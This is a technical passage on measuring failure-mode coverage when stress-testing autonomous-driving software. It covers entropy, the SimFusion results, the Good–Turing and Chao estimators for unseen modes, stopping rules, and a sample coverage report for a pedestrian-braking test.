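### The share of known modes and how evenly a search finds them

Once an engineer has grouped the counterexamples by cause, the most direct measure is the fraction of existing failure modes that were found. Since nobody knows how many exist, researchers use a reference set, such as planted faults or all the modes found by any of the methods they compare.

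Entropy adds information about balance. If a search found $m$ modes and a share $p_i$ of its failures belongs to mode $i$, the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\ln p_i.$$

The cross-entropy search that produced 49 orange failures and one dark failure found both modes, so its share of modes found is 100%. But its entropy is only 0.14, whereas 25 failures of each kind would give an entropy of 1. Low entropy suggests that the search found some modes almost by chance and might miss them with another random seed.

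*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. Its falsifier uses a detailed simulator and a simplified one. A classifier predicts whether the two would agree on a scenario's verdict, and if it is confident that they would, the scenario runs only in the simplified simulator. The paper compares this method with using either simulator alone, and with a surrogate model that predicts scores and skips the detailed simulation when its prediction is clear enough.

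The tests covered emergency braking for a pedestrian and a car cutting in, both with the driving software Autoware Mini, and a highway lane change with the motion planner FrenetiX. Autoware Mini detected obstacles by lidar and used its camera only for traffic lights, so the results don't show how well the method finds vision failures.

The reference set consists of clusters of failures pooled from all four methods. The failures were clustered by features of the run, such as the smallest distance and the highest speed. A cluster needed at least three failures in the Autoware tests and six in the highway test. A method covers a cluster if it found at least one of the failures in it.

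| Method | Braking: coverage / entropy | Cut-in: coverage / entropy | Highway: coverage / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator only | 23% / 64% | 0% / 0% | 22% / 31% |
| Detailed simulator only | 60% / 80% | 83% / 32% | 77% / 48% |
| Surrogate model | 11% / 91% | 17% / 7% | 55% / 54% |
| SimFusion | 94% / 43% | 100% / 34% | 88% / 58% |

In the braking test, the surrogate method had the highest entropy and the lowest coverage. This is possible only if entropy is calculated over just the clusters that each method found. A search that finds only two of 20 modes, but finds them equally often, then has an entropy of 100%, so entropy is meaningful only alongside coverage. The surrogate method also found an average of 164 failures, compared with 76 for the detailed simulator alone, but in far fewer clusters.

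SimFusion's average coverage of 94% is measured against the clusters found by these four methods, so a failure mode that all four missed can't lower the score. SimFusion also contributed 43% to 49% of the failures in each pool, so the clusters tend to form where it found many failures. A fairer reference set would include failures from a method outside the comparison, such as a long random test.

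The minimum cluster size also excludes from the count any failure mode that the four methods together triggered only once or twice. These rare modes are the best evidence that others remain undiscovered.

Runs in a simplified simulator shouldn't count as full tests either. Sorokin and colleagues used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified one, and 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the highway test.

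### Estimating how many modes are still unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch animals and want to know how many species they have missed. There are probably more to find if many species have turned up only once, and few left to find if every species has turned up many times. Two standard formulas quantify this reasoning, and engineers can apply them to failure modes.

Suppose 400 random runs of a delivery robot produce 40 independent failures. An engineer sorts them into six modes, which occurred 20, 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1 times. The number of failures is $n=40$, the number of modes seen exactly once is $f_1=2$, and the number seen exactly twice is $f_2=1$.

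The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode:

$$P(\text{new mode})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{2}{40}=5\%.$$

To see why this works, we can imagine that each of the 40 failures in turn had happened last. That failure would have revealed a new mode only if no other failure shared its mode, which is true for two of the 40. At this rate, a new mode should appear after about 20 more failures, or 200 more runs of the robot.

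Chao's formula estimates the total number of modes from the number observed:

$$\text{modes}\approx 6+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=6+\frac{2^2}{2\times 1}=8.$$

The two results are consistent because the unseen modes are rare. An estimated two of the eight modes, or a quarter, are still unseen, but they cause only about 5% of failures. Which number matters more depends on how serious the failures are. A rare mode that injures someone is worth more effort than a common one that makes the robot stop unnecessarily.

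Both estimates are rough when they rest on two or three modes. The data above are compatible with anywhere from a less than 1% to a well over 10% chance that the next failure is new. Chao's formula estimates only a lower bound on the number of modes, because any number of extremely rare ones could exist without affecting the counts. It is also undefined when $f_2$ is zero. A version for small samples replaces the last term with $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, which gives 6.5 modes here instead of 8.

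The estimates also depend on sorting the failures into modes correctly. If the two failures that occurred once turn out to have the same cause, there are five modes and none of them occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate then drops from 5% to zero, and Chao's from eight modes to five. Engineers should therefore start by investigating the failures that occurred only once, and repeat the calculation with any other plausible grouping.

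### Why a falsifier's own failures give the wrong answer

Both formulas assume that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The failures a falsifier finds are not, so the estimates can be too high or too low.

The Good–Turing formula gives a 2% chance that the next failure is of a new kind, based on the 49 orange failures and one dark failure from the cross-entropy search. But the search had narrowed to orange on orange by then, so it could not find a defect that needed other colours. The counts are also misleading about the known modes, since dark clothing causes 2% of the search's failures but about 18% of those in random scenes.

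A search that excludes each mode after finding it once has the opposite problem. After six failures it will have found six modes, each seen once, so the formula will give a 100% chance that the next failure will belong to a new mode, even if no other modes exist.

A separate batch of random runs solves this problem. Its failures are independent, so the engineer can apply both formulas to them and leave out the falsifier's failures.

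The engineer can also use the batch to estimate how complete the falsifier's list of modes is. They finish the search and finalize the list before drawing the random scenarios. Suppose the falsifier found five of the robot's six modes, and 39 of the 40 random failures belong to those five. An estimated 2.5% of failures then come from modes the falsifier missed, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 13%. This calculation requires no assumption about how the falsifier searched.

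The estimate requires enough random failures. If the robot failed in one run out of 100 instead of one out of ten, 400 runs would produce about four failures, too few for a useful estimate. The engineer could draw the batch from a distribution that makes failures more likely, as long as that distribution stays fixed for the whole batch. The unweighted estimates would then describe failures under that distribution, not the original one.

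Random batches also can't provide evidence about modes that the scenario program can't produce, such as failures in rain if it never generates rain.

### When to stop

No single measure is a sufficient reason to stop, so a stopping rule should combine several. The team should write it down before testing begins, since it is otherwise tempting to stop after the first encouraging result. For the pedestrian crossing, the rule could require all of the following:

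1. Each of the 48 combinations of colours and car models has had at least five runs.
2. The engineer has confirmed the cause of every known mode and, where it depends on a continuous parameter, located the edge of the failing region, for example to within one degree of sun height.
3. The falsifier, with all known modes excluded, has completed 300 runs in a row without finding a new one.
4. A fresh batch of 500 random runs contains no failure from an unlisted mode.

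If the last condition holds, the $3/n$ bound implies with 95% confidence that unknown modes cause failures in fewer than 0.6% of scenes. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs, or about 33 hours at 40 seconds each.

If the batch reveals a new mode, the engineer adds it to the list, searches again and draws another batch. Repeating this until a batch is clean, meaning it reveals no new mode, weakens the result. If unknown modes cause failures in 0.6% of scenes, a batch of 500 has a 5% chance of being clean, but three such batches have a 14% chance of including at least one clean batch. The team should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance, or make each new batch larger.

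If the budget runs out before all four conditions hold, testing ends anyway, and the report should list the unmet conditions. Retraining the network means starting the testing again, because the new version may fail in new ways.

### A sample coverage statement

Suppose the falsifier finds a third defect at the pedestrian crossing after 110 of its 420 runs, and nothing new in the other 310. The network misses pedestrians in grey clothing in front of a white van when the sun is more than 55 degrees above the horizon. This affects about 1 scene in 530, so it isn't surprising that the first 500 random runs didn't include it. The final batch of 500 contains 39 failures, all from the three known modes. The team could then report:

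The team tested the original braking software, before any retraining, in a game engine with one forward camera. In each scene, one pedestrian crosses from the right at 1–2 m/s, 2.5–4.5 seconds before the car would arrive, and the two would collide if the car did not brake. The car drives at 8–14 m/s, the sun is 5–60° above the horizon, and the scenes use four clothing colours and 12 combinations of parked-car model and colour. The team used 1,640 runs, which took about 18 hours: 500 initial random runs, 420 falsifier runs, 500 final random runs, and 220 runs to check the setup, repeat failures, test causes and locate the edges of the failure modes. They found three failure modes: the network misses pedestrians in orange clothing in front of an orange car, in dark clothing when the sun is below 8°, and in grey clothing in front of a white van when the sun is above 55°. All 39 failures in the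 final random batch belong to these modes, so with 95% confidence, other modes cause failures in fewer than 0.6% of scenes drawn from this scenario program. This is not a failure rate for real roads. The tests did not include rain, fog, night, wet roads, a dirty lens, a camera fault, children, cyclists, groups, pedestrians crossing from the left, other clothing colours, bends, or speeds above 14 m/s.
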